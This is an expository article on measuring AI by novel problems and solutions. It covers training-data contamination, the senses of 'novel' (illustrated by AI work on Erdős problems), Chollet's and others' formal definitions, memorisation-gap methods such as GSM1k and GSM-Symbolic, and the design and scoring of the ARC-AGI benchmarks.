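# Measuring AI by Novel Problems and Novel Solutions

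## What counts as a novel problem, a novel solution and open-ended capability

Researchers mostly measure artificial intelligence with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test inputs, such as exam questions, programming tasks or games, for which examiners already know the right outcome and can score a system's output. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because every team faces the same test and can easily rerun it. Two newer kinds of measurement go further: tests with problems that a system cannot have seen before, and counts of how often a system produces solutions that nobody had. People cite both as evidence of open-ended capability, the ability to keep producing new and useful results without a fixed list of tasks. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on what "novel" means, and researchers use the word in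 several senses.

### Why a high score can mean recall

A language model learns from training data, a very large body of text that developers collect mostly from the web. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in that text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of a problem as well as verbatim copies. According to the paper, this material gets in because developers scrape the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials reproduce worked solutions, and some practitioners deliberately add test items to rank higher on a leaderboard.

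Even so, verbatim copies are common. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for finding exact strings in web-scale text, reports that a large majority of the contaminated test items it found had the question and answer together. A model trained on text containing both may return the answer without doing the work the question was meant to require. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which researchers deliberately put benchmark items into the training data. They found that this improved test scores more when models were larger and when items were repeated more often.

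Writing a new benchmark helps only for a while. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that copies soon spread across repositories, forums and derived datasets. The next round of training data then includes them.

### New to the system, new to the world

A case from mathematics shows how many things "novel" can mean. In 2023 Thomas Bloom launched a website to catalogue the many unsolved conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025 a team led from Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini, on the 700 problems then listed as open, and it found a simple counterexample for Problem 397. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Harmonic's Aristotle system, independently found the same counterexample. Problem 397 then turned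 out to be a variant of a 2012 question from a test that China uses to pick its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The problem was new to the system only if it was absent from the model's training data and from anything the model could look up during the test. A variant had been in circulation for thirteen years, so the problem may not have been new to the system even though it was labeled "open".

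A model can see a problem without seeing its solution, so whether the solution was new to the system is a separate question. The team read the log of Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that the agent had taken the argument from a published source. They could not rule out that the model had absorbed it during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

A solution is new to the world if nobody has previously found or published it. By that standard the counterexample is not new, however Aletheia arrived at it.

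A problem can be new to an AI system even though its solution is already known. For example, a puzzle written yesterday for a test is new to the system, but its author already has the answer. An old result can also have a new argument. After an AI system solved Erdős Problem 281, people found an earlier solution in the literature, but the two solutions differ. So anyone who claims that something is new to the world has to specify whether the result is new or only the argument for it.

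One sense of novelty does reliably imply another, because a solution that exists nowhere cannot be in anyone's training data. The research organisation Epoch AI relies on this for a set of 68 Erdős problems with no known solution as of August 2026, reasoning that a model whose training data end earlier cannot have learned one. Problem 397 shows the limit of this inference, because a literature search can establish only that nobody has located a solution, not that none exists.

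### Boden's kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made the question "new to whom?" central to the study of creativity. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who had it, no matter how many others had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if it is P-creative and has never occurred before in history. Aletheia's counterexample is therefore P-creative at best, and not even that if the model was reproducing its training data.

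H-creativity corresponds to "new to the world", but P-creativity, as researchers measure it, corresponds only roughly to "new to the system". In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) study P-creativity in language models because they consider H-creativity nearly impossible to validate, except on a narrow set of known problems whose solutions are unknown but checkable. They add that the gap between the two is closing, because the more human writing a model has absorbed, the fewer ideas are new to it but already known to people. Their measure scores a response by its quality and its average distance from a reference set of responses to the same prompt. *CreativeBench* (2026) similarly measures the distance between a model's correct solution and its default one. Neither measure compares responses with the training data, so a model that recited the 2012 olympiad solution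 once in a thousand attempts could score as creative because that answer differed from its usual ones.

Boden also distinguishes three ways new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within a "conceptual space", an accepted style of thinking with mostly unstated rules, and finds ideas that the rules allow but nobody had thought of. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Boden's example is the benzene ring. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that the string could close, and this led to aromatic chemistry. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) extends the scheme to AI, classing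 move 37 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as exploratory and Einstein's relativity as transformational.

The line between exploring and transforming is blurry. Some theorists hold that transformation is just exploration at a higher level. Boden replies that exploration leaves the initial rules unchanged. But she concedes that any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether a given change is superficial or fundamental.

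How an idea came about does not determine whether it is historically new. Shakespeare's image of sleep as something that knits up a ravelled sleeve combines two ordinary ideas, and it is H-creative, assuming Shakespeare did not borrow it. A mathematical solution assembled from known ideas or techniques can also be historically new. Erdős Problem 728 was open when GPT-5.2 Pro solved it, though *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the problem minor and says it was solved with known methods. Boden thinks the vast majority of historically creative work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory. Requiring transformation before crediting a machine with anything new would set a standard that most working scientists seldom meet.

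### Chollet's definition of intelligence

A system might solve an unfamiliar problem because its developers have supplied it with nearly everything relevant, or because it learns quickly from very little. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built a definition of intelligence on this difference. When a person plays chess well, observers can infer a general ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing chess. The inference fails for a program, because its developers can "buy" any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, what it experienced and how far it had to generalise. In lightly simplified notation:

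$$
I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T\in \text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\cdot\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]
$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ the value that the tester places on solving it. The sum runs over the training histories $C$ that bring the system to that level, each with probability $p_C$. The fraction carries the main idea. Its three terms all use one yardstick, the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

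- $P_T$, the priors, is the share of that program which the system supplies before any training on the task.
- $E_{T,C}$, the experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training.
- $GD_{T,C}$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share that someone would still have to write if they already had the starting system and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations.

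If the olympiad solution was in Aletheia's training data, and the trained model is treated as the starting system, then the priors for Problem 397 are close to 1, the generalisation difficulty is close to 0, and solving the problem earns almost no credit. If the data contained nothing like the solution, the priors are low, the difficulty is high, and the same answer earns a great deal of credit. The formula cannot be used to score a real system, because no general procedure can compute the length of a shortest program, but it is useful for designing tests. Chollet offers it as a helpful definition and does not insist that it is the only valid one.

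Chollet also grades generalisation by how much new situations differ from old ones. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every position does not generalise, since it faces no uncertainty. Local generalisation handles new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in unseen photographs. Broad generalisation handles a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would show this. Extreme generalisation handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier situations, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except living things.

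Test designers also need to distinguish system-centric generalisation, which concerns situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which concerns situations new to both the system and its developers. The second is a stricter demand, because developers who know what kind of problem is coming can prepare the system for it without showing it the test items. The ARC-AGI puzzles and games are Chollet's attempt to apply the definition, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines artificial general intelligence as matching the learning efficiency of humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a benchmark of this sort may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. This is a fair concern about the test but a weaker objection to Chollet's definition, which lets the tester choose the range of tasks.

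### A formal definition of open-endedness

Chollet uses the term "open-ended" for systems capable of extreme generalisation but does not define it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines it in terms of a system and an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$, such as designs, proofs or successive versions of a game-playing program. The observer, who has seen the sequence up to time $t$, predicts a later artifact $X_T$ with error $\ell(t,T)$. The system is open-ended for this observer if and only if the sequence is novel and learnable.

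Novelty:

$$
\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]
$$

Learnability:

$$
\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\in(t,T):\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]
$$

Novelty means that if the observer's knowledge is frozen at any moment, there is always a less predictable artifact later in the sequence. Learnability means that the observer predicts any given future artifact better after seeing more of the sequence. Each condition excludes cases that the other allows. A television showing random static is learnable until the observer has worked out the distribution of the noise, but after that no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the sequence is not novel. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, each switch is a surprise, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one,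 so the sequence is not learnable.

"Novel" here means new to an observer, rather than to the system or the world. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but learn nothing from them, an aerospace engineering student would find them novel and learnable, and a superintelligent alien might understand them all and find nothing new. The definition applies to whole sequences, so a single result, such as the counterexample to Problem 397, cannot be open-ended. An open-ended system can also be narrow. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended although it plays only Go. They count AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, as open-ended for about a month of training, after which the novelty levels off.

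Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system could produce novel and learnable artifacts forever without getting better at anything. Hughes and colleagues leave it to the observer's choice of error measure to decide which features are interesting, and that does not obviously meet the objection, since an interesting sequence need not be an improving one. Zhu and Van Roy instead ask how much information about its environment an agent needs in order to reach a given level of reward:

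$$
B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A)
$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $A$ for the agent's action, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for the average reward it brings, and $I(\theta;A)$ for the information the action carries about those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the average of this quantity growing at least in proportion to time. An environment with a finite number $N$ of actions is never open-ended, because an action can carry at most $\log N$ of information. The theory covers only simple settings of repeated choice, but a finite list of test problems has a similar limit, because it can't measure further progress once a system has solved them all.

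### The basic form of the rate

Nobody can observe an endless sequence, so in practice researchers count. The basic form of a novel-solution rate is

$$
\text{novel-solution rate}=\frac{\text{accepted new solutions}}{\text{problems posed}}
$$

where the denominator is the problem pool, the full set of problems that the system was given, though attempts, money or time can take its place. For the Aletheia run, Feng and colleagues count 4 seemingly new solutions to 700 problems, or about 0.6%. Four things can go wrong in such a figure, and their paper documents trouble with each.

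In Bloom's database of Erdős problems, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and did not find one. Sawhney and Sellke, in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the database had not marked as solved. In the Aletheia run, faulty or ambiguous wording caused more trouble than overlooked solutions. Human graders found 63 answers technically correct, but 50 of these solved a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one.

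Aletheia's verifier, which checks proposed solutions without knowing the answer in advance, passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of them and judged 137 fundamentally flawed. Experts can also disagree. Of five mathematicians who graded the first answer to Problem 1051, four accepted it and one did not, and debate did not settle the disagreement.

The longest and hardest part of the work was checking whether solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. The number of seemingly new solutions fell from nine to four, and Feng and colleagues regard even their final classification as an upper bound on novelty. Problem 397 was eventually classified as a rediscovery.

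Counting every problem that Aletheia "addressed" gives a higher figure for the run, 13 out of 700. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading this as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that the agent only found in the literature and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Dividing the 13 by the 200 graded answers instead gives 6.5%, more than ten times the rate of new solutions across all 700 problems.

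## Testing whether a model has memorised the answers

When a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can search the data for test items. The companies behind the leading models keep theirs private, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it is recalling answers. Most methods compare its accuracy on public test items with its accuracy on new items of the same kind and difficulty:

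$$
G = A_{\text{public}} - A_{\text{new}}
$$

A large value of $G$, the memorisation gap, suggests that the model owes part of its public score to answers it saw in training.

### What the gap measures

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share $m$ of the public items and solves any other item with probability $s$. Its accuracy is then $m+(1-m)s$ on the public items and $s$ on the new ones, which gives

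$$
G = m(1-s)
$$

If the model has memorised 20% of the public items and can solve 70% of the rest, it scores 76% on the public set and 70% on the new one, a gap of 6 points. A stronger model that has memorised the same 20% but can solve 95% of the rest scores 96% and 95%, a gap of 1 point. So the gap measures how much memorised answers raised the score, and it can be very small even when the model has memorised many answers.

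A difference in difficulty between the public and new items can produce the same figures without any memorisation. A model that has memorised nothing might solve 76% of the public items. If 30% of the new items contain larger numbers, and the model solves only 56% of those, its accuracy on the new set is 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 56% = 70%. The gap is again 6 points, but none of it comes from memorisation. New items that are too easy can hide real memorisation.

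A 6-point gap could also easily be due to chance if there are only 100 public items, because at 76% accuracy the standard error is about 4 points. With 1,000 items, the standard error is a little over 1 point.

### A matched new test set

Much of this research uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI created a matching set, GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from language models.

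The writers saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps and wrote new ones that took the same number. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from it. This cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,419. After a further audit, the team dropped more problems to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, because models tend to do worse with larger numbers.

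GSM1k seems to match GSM8K well. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

Other models lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed almost no drop. Even models with a large drop could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

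The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. In the formula, $s$ was close to 1, so the gap would have been small for almost any $m$.

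A gap can also have causes other than copies of the test in the training data. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, as a sign of whether it had been trained on that text. This probability correlated with the gap, but only at 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability, and their training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet they had hardly any gap. Developers can create a gap without copying any test items, by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

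### Changing the numbers or the wording

Templates are a cheaper source of new items. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 GSM8K problems, replaced their names and numbers with variables, and generated 50 versions of each. These are some of their results:

| Model | Original 100 problems (%) | New versions (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.6 |
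| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 79.1 | 7.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | −1.5 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. Their table is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because GPT-4o shows no gap between the original and new versions, and o1-mini does better on the new ones.

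The evidence of memorisation in the weaker models has also shrunk. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the original 25 models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Its analysis accounted for some templates being harder than others and for 50 versions of one question not being 50 independent questions. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after the team adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which the team found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who used a different significance test, concede that their own results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

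Rewording a problem while keeping its numbers avoids this mismatch. *GSM-SEM* (2026) presents a way to generate such variants, which keep the original answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 GSM8K problems into 4,473 tests through changes including paraphrases, typing errors, new layouts and irrelevant sentences. The stronger models among the four tested, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, coped well with changes to wording and layout. All four fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, but that is a different weakness from memorisation.

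On grade-school arithmetic, the leading models had almost no gap in 2024, and strong models from 2025 still do well when problems are reworded. However, rewording a problem doesn't change its answer, so a model that recognises the problem can still recite the answer. Changing the numbers prevents this, but may also change the difficulty.

Rewording a problem or changing its numbers exposes word-for-word memorisation. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data with up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to nearly its maximum. Either change to the problems reduced accuracy to about zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 1 also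 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones.

### Changing the rules

A model might memorise a procedure that works only under familiar conditions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by changing the rules of 11 tasks. For example, 25 plus 38 is 63 in ordinary arithmetic but 64 in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. Other "counterfactual" tasks use a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero, or a chess board with the knights and bishops swapped.

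A model could fail such a task because it had misunderstood the new rule, so the team added simpler questions to check its understanding. In base 9, for example, they asked which number comes after a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse under the new rules than under the standard ones. In arithmetic, some models' scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests that their skill depended partly on how often they had seen a base in training. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

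Here, too, the two versions of a task may differ in difficulty. A musician who wants the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also found that models that did well under the usual rules mostly did well under the new ones, and concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. All four models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date, but the design remains useful.

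### Splitting problems by date

A model's training data cannot include problems published after its cutoff date. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports how a model with a July 2024 cutoff did on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 11 of the 30 (36.7%) from 2025.

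Most of the 22-point gap between the older problems and the newer ones from 2025 came from unfinished answers, so it is not clear evidence of heavy memorisation. The model completed its reasoning on 62.0% of the older problems and 36.7% of the newer ones. When it finished, it was right 90.3% of the time on the older problems and every time on the newer ones. When it didn't finish, it was still right on 6.6% of the older problems but none of the newer ones, which the paper attributes to partial memorisation. Those answers account for only about 2.5 points of the gap. The paper attributes the rest to the newer problems being harder or less like the training data. That is plausible, but having seen a problem before could also help a model finish, and splitting the problems by date cannot separate the two effects.

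*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports a date split on newer models, though for forecasting rather than problem solving. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often various AI agents succeed on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. For agents whose results came out after the model's cutoff, the average error rose from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 points for Opus 4.1. Neither increase was statistically significant, but there were only 11 post-cutoff agents for one model and 8 for the other, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

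Dates can also be misleading, because a newly published problem may be a variant of an old one. Erdős Problem 397, for example, was a variant of a 2012 olympiad question.

### Private sets and marker strings

A private test set does not depend on dates. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k off the web and promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. To test commercial models, they had to send the problems to the companies' servers, so they held back some further problems that had passed the same checks in case the first set leaked. Research problems with unpublished solutions apply the same idea to much harder material.

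Some benchmark authors instead publish their test with a marker, a long random string, in every file. Developers can then remove any file that contains the marker from their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete the string. If it can, the training data almost certainly included a marked file, though the model may not remember the answers in it. Failure to complete the string is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the problems, because anyone who pastes one into a forum is likely to leave out the marker.

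### Testing memory of the questions

Another way to test whether a model remembers a multiple-choice question is to hide one wrong option and ask the model to supply it. The option's exact wording does not follow from the question, so a correct guess suggests memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports that leading commercial models can restore missing options from MMLU, a popular exam benchmark, far more often than they would by chance.

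This method still finds signs of exposure in models from 2026. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied it to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all three correctly guessed options from existing benchmarks much more often than those from newly generated problems. They sometimes guessed the new options too, possibly because the options followed a pattern. Guessing rates, like accuracy, therefore need a baseline from unseen problems.

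In *CRESOWLVE*, Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues (2026) tested models on CresOWLve, a benchmark of 2,061 puzzles from the public archive of the Russian quiz show "What? Where? When?", in Russian and in English translation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, solved 85.7% of the puzzles in Russian and 76.0% in English. The researchers investigated this suspicious difference.

To find out whether Gemini had seen the Russian originals, the team took 580 puzzles that it had solved only in Russian and set it to low reasoning effort, so that it would rely more on memory. For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote three versions with a few words changed. In the first round, Gemini had to pick the original from these three versions, labelled A to C, or choose D, "none of the above", which was correct. It chose B only 10% of the time and C only 8%, so it had no bias towards those positions. In the second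 round, the team put the original in position B or C. Gemini picked it 73% of the time on average, against 25% for random guessing.

This is strong evidence that the model had seen the questions, but weaker evidence that it had memorised the answers. Gemini may sometimes have picked the original because it read more naturally than the altered versions, and the team did not test for this by running the quiz on puzzles the model could not have seen. The 73% also does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the 580 puzzles were the most suspicious ones. The difference between languages need not come from memory either, since translation can spoil a puzzle. Recall alone would not explain why GPT-5.4's advantage in Russian grew from 6 to 15 points when it reasoned before answering.

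### Leaks that leave no gap

All the comparisons of accuracy assume that a leak helps only with the leaked items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that this can be badly wrong. They studied "semantic duplicates", training items that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one duplicate in the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. Developers usually filter their data by looking for matching text, but no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

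The team then split several benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. Splitting a single benchmark largely avoids a mismatch in difficulty between the seen and unseen questions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) uses a similar design, with 660 leaked and 659 unleaked GSM8K questions. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, Olmo's accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so the memorisation gap was close to zero although training on lookalikes had raised the score. With a realistic 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

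Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, so the model seems to have become better at MuSR without becoming better at reasoning in general. That conclusion is somewhat uncertain for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the comparison benchmark. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, memorised answers did not help at all with altered problems. Their largest model had 344 million parameters, while Olmo 3 had 7 billion. Olmo 3 also trained on step-by-step solutions, which probably carry over to similar problems better than copied text does. If so, the gap between scores on original and altered problems is least reliable as a test of memorisation for the most capable models.

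Translation hides leaks much as paraphrase does. A filter that searches for the English text of a CresOWLve puzzle will not find the Russian original, but a model trained on the original may still have memorised the answer.

A date split doesn't work if the model can search the web during the test, because it could find the answers to both old and new problems online and score equally well on them. A private set still works if neither the problems nor close variants are on the web. Otherwise, testers have to turn search off or check what the model looked up.

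### New problems and familiar methods

Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, measure the novelty of a benchmark without testing any models. They convert the text of each problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. If $p$ is the distribution of embeddings in an existing dataset and $q$ the distribution in a new one, then

$$
\text{Novelty} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx
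$$

The value is high when many of the new problems lie where the old dataset has few. Garg and colleagues estimate it by comparing each new problem's distance from nearby old problems with its distance from nearby new ones. As expected, HumanEval, a set of Python exercises similar to MBPP, has low novelty relative to MBPP, and harder collections of programming problems have high novelty.

The formula compares a new dataset with one chosen dataset, whereas a model's training data may include much of the web, so the formula does not measure contamination. Garg and colleagues say that their work does not directly address how to create contamination-free benchmarks. High novelty can even make a benchmark less suitable for calculating a memorisation gap, because problems that look very different from the old ones may also differ in difficulty. GSM1k was useful because people could hardly tell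 it from GSM8K.

That similarity also limits what a small gap can show. If two sets match well and the gap is small, memorised answers contributed little to the score. But GSM1k problems need only the same basic arithmetic as GSM8K, so a model may solve them with a method it learned from thousands of worked examples. Counterfactual tasks demand more flexibility, but Wu and colleagues deliberately kept the general reasoning procedure the same, and they note that base-9 addition is not a novel concept. Comparing accuracy cannot establish whether a method is new or a recombination of known ones, because accuracy depends only on whether the answer is right.

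## Puzzles and games written for the test: the ARC-AGI series

Each problem in the ARC-AGI tests has its own rule, so a method learned from earlier problems is not supposed to be enough to solve it. In GSM1k, by contrast, a model can solve every problem with the same few steps of arithmetic. François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, now develops the series and runs a yearly contest with cash prizes. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small video games.

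### The grid puzzles

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

A made-up puzzle shows how this works. In the first pair, the input contains a blue shape of six cells, a red shape of four cells and a single green cell. The output contains only the six-cell shape, now green. One possible rule is "turn the blue shape green and delete the rest". In the second pair, the input contains a yellow shape of five cells, a blue shape of three cells and a single red cell, and the output is the five-cell shape in red. That rule fails here, because the blue shape is gone and nothing is green. "Keep the largest shape and give it the colour of the smallest" fits both pairs, so the solver applies it to the test grid.

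Solving this puzzle requires seeing touching cells as one object and comparing sizes, but it doesn't require language or factual knowledge. Chollet restricts the puzzles to "core knowledge", the basic ideas about objects, counting and geometry that people acquire very early in life. People and machines then start with roughly the same relevant knowledge, so the score should depend on how well they work out each rule.

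ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules, which may take several steps or depend on interpreting a symbol. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure they were solvable. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, reports that people need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

### Games without instructions

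ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

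In the game ls20, a new player learns by pressing keys how to move a block around a maze. The maze's exit is shut. The player has to notice that a small symbol in the corner of the screen differs from the one on the exit, and that moving onto a certain tile rotates the corner symbol. When the two symbols match, the exit opens and the level ends. Moves use up energy, and a player who runs out loses one of three lives. *Memento 3* (2026) describes a fog in the last level that hides everything outside the player's immediate surroundings.

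Random key presses complete the first level of ls20 about once in 355 tries. The designers allow some luck on opening levels, but they generally require that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

They also try to make each game different from existing video games and from the other games in the set. They check this by asking whether one program could solve two of the games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. This check is a practical version of the program-length measure in Chollet's definition.

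### Human testing and private sets

The foundation tests candidate games on members of the public in San Francisco. Participants receive \$115–\$140 for a 90-minute session and \$5 for each game they solve. Ten people try each game once, without instructions. A game can enter the benchmark only if at least two of them complete every level. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

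The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people in ten solved each one. A typical person might not solve them all.

The finished games form three sets:

- The 25 public games show people and developers what the format is like.
- The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games will leak.
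- Another 55 games are fully private and serve for the contest, where systems run without internet access.

The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. This is a change from ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public puzzles for every private one.

### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 scores a system by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which compares the number of actions the system takes with the number first-time human players took. An action is a command that affects the game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level counts as an action, but reasoning and running code between moves do not.

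In simplified notation, the technical paper's formula for the score on a single level is

$$
S=\left[\min\left\{1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right\}\right]^{2}
$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the system took, and $h$ is the human baseline. The foundation sets the baseline at the upper median of the action counts for everyone who completed the level, which is the third-lowest count if four or five people finished. The system scores zero on any level it does not complete.

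Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. A system that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 64%, one that takes 40 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores 4%. Official runs stop at five times the baseline because a slower system would score less than 4%.

Later levels count for more, because level $l$ has weight $l$. In a game with $n$ levels, the weights add up to $n(n+1)/2$. If the system completes the first $k$ levels and scores $S_l$ on level $l$, its score for the game is

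$$
E=\min\left\{\frac{k(k+1)}{n(n+1)},\ \frac{2}{n(n+1)}\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l\right\}
$$

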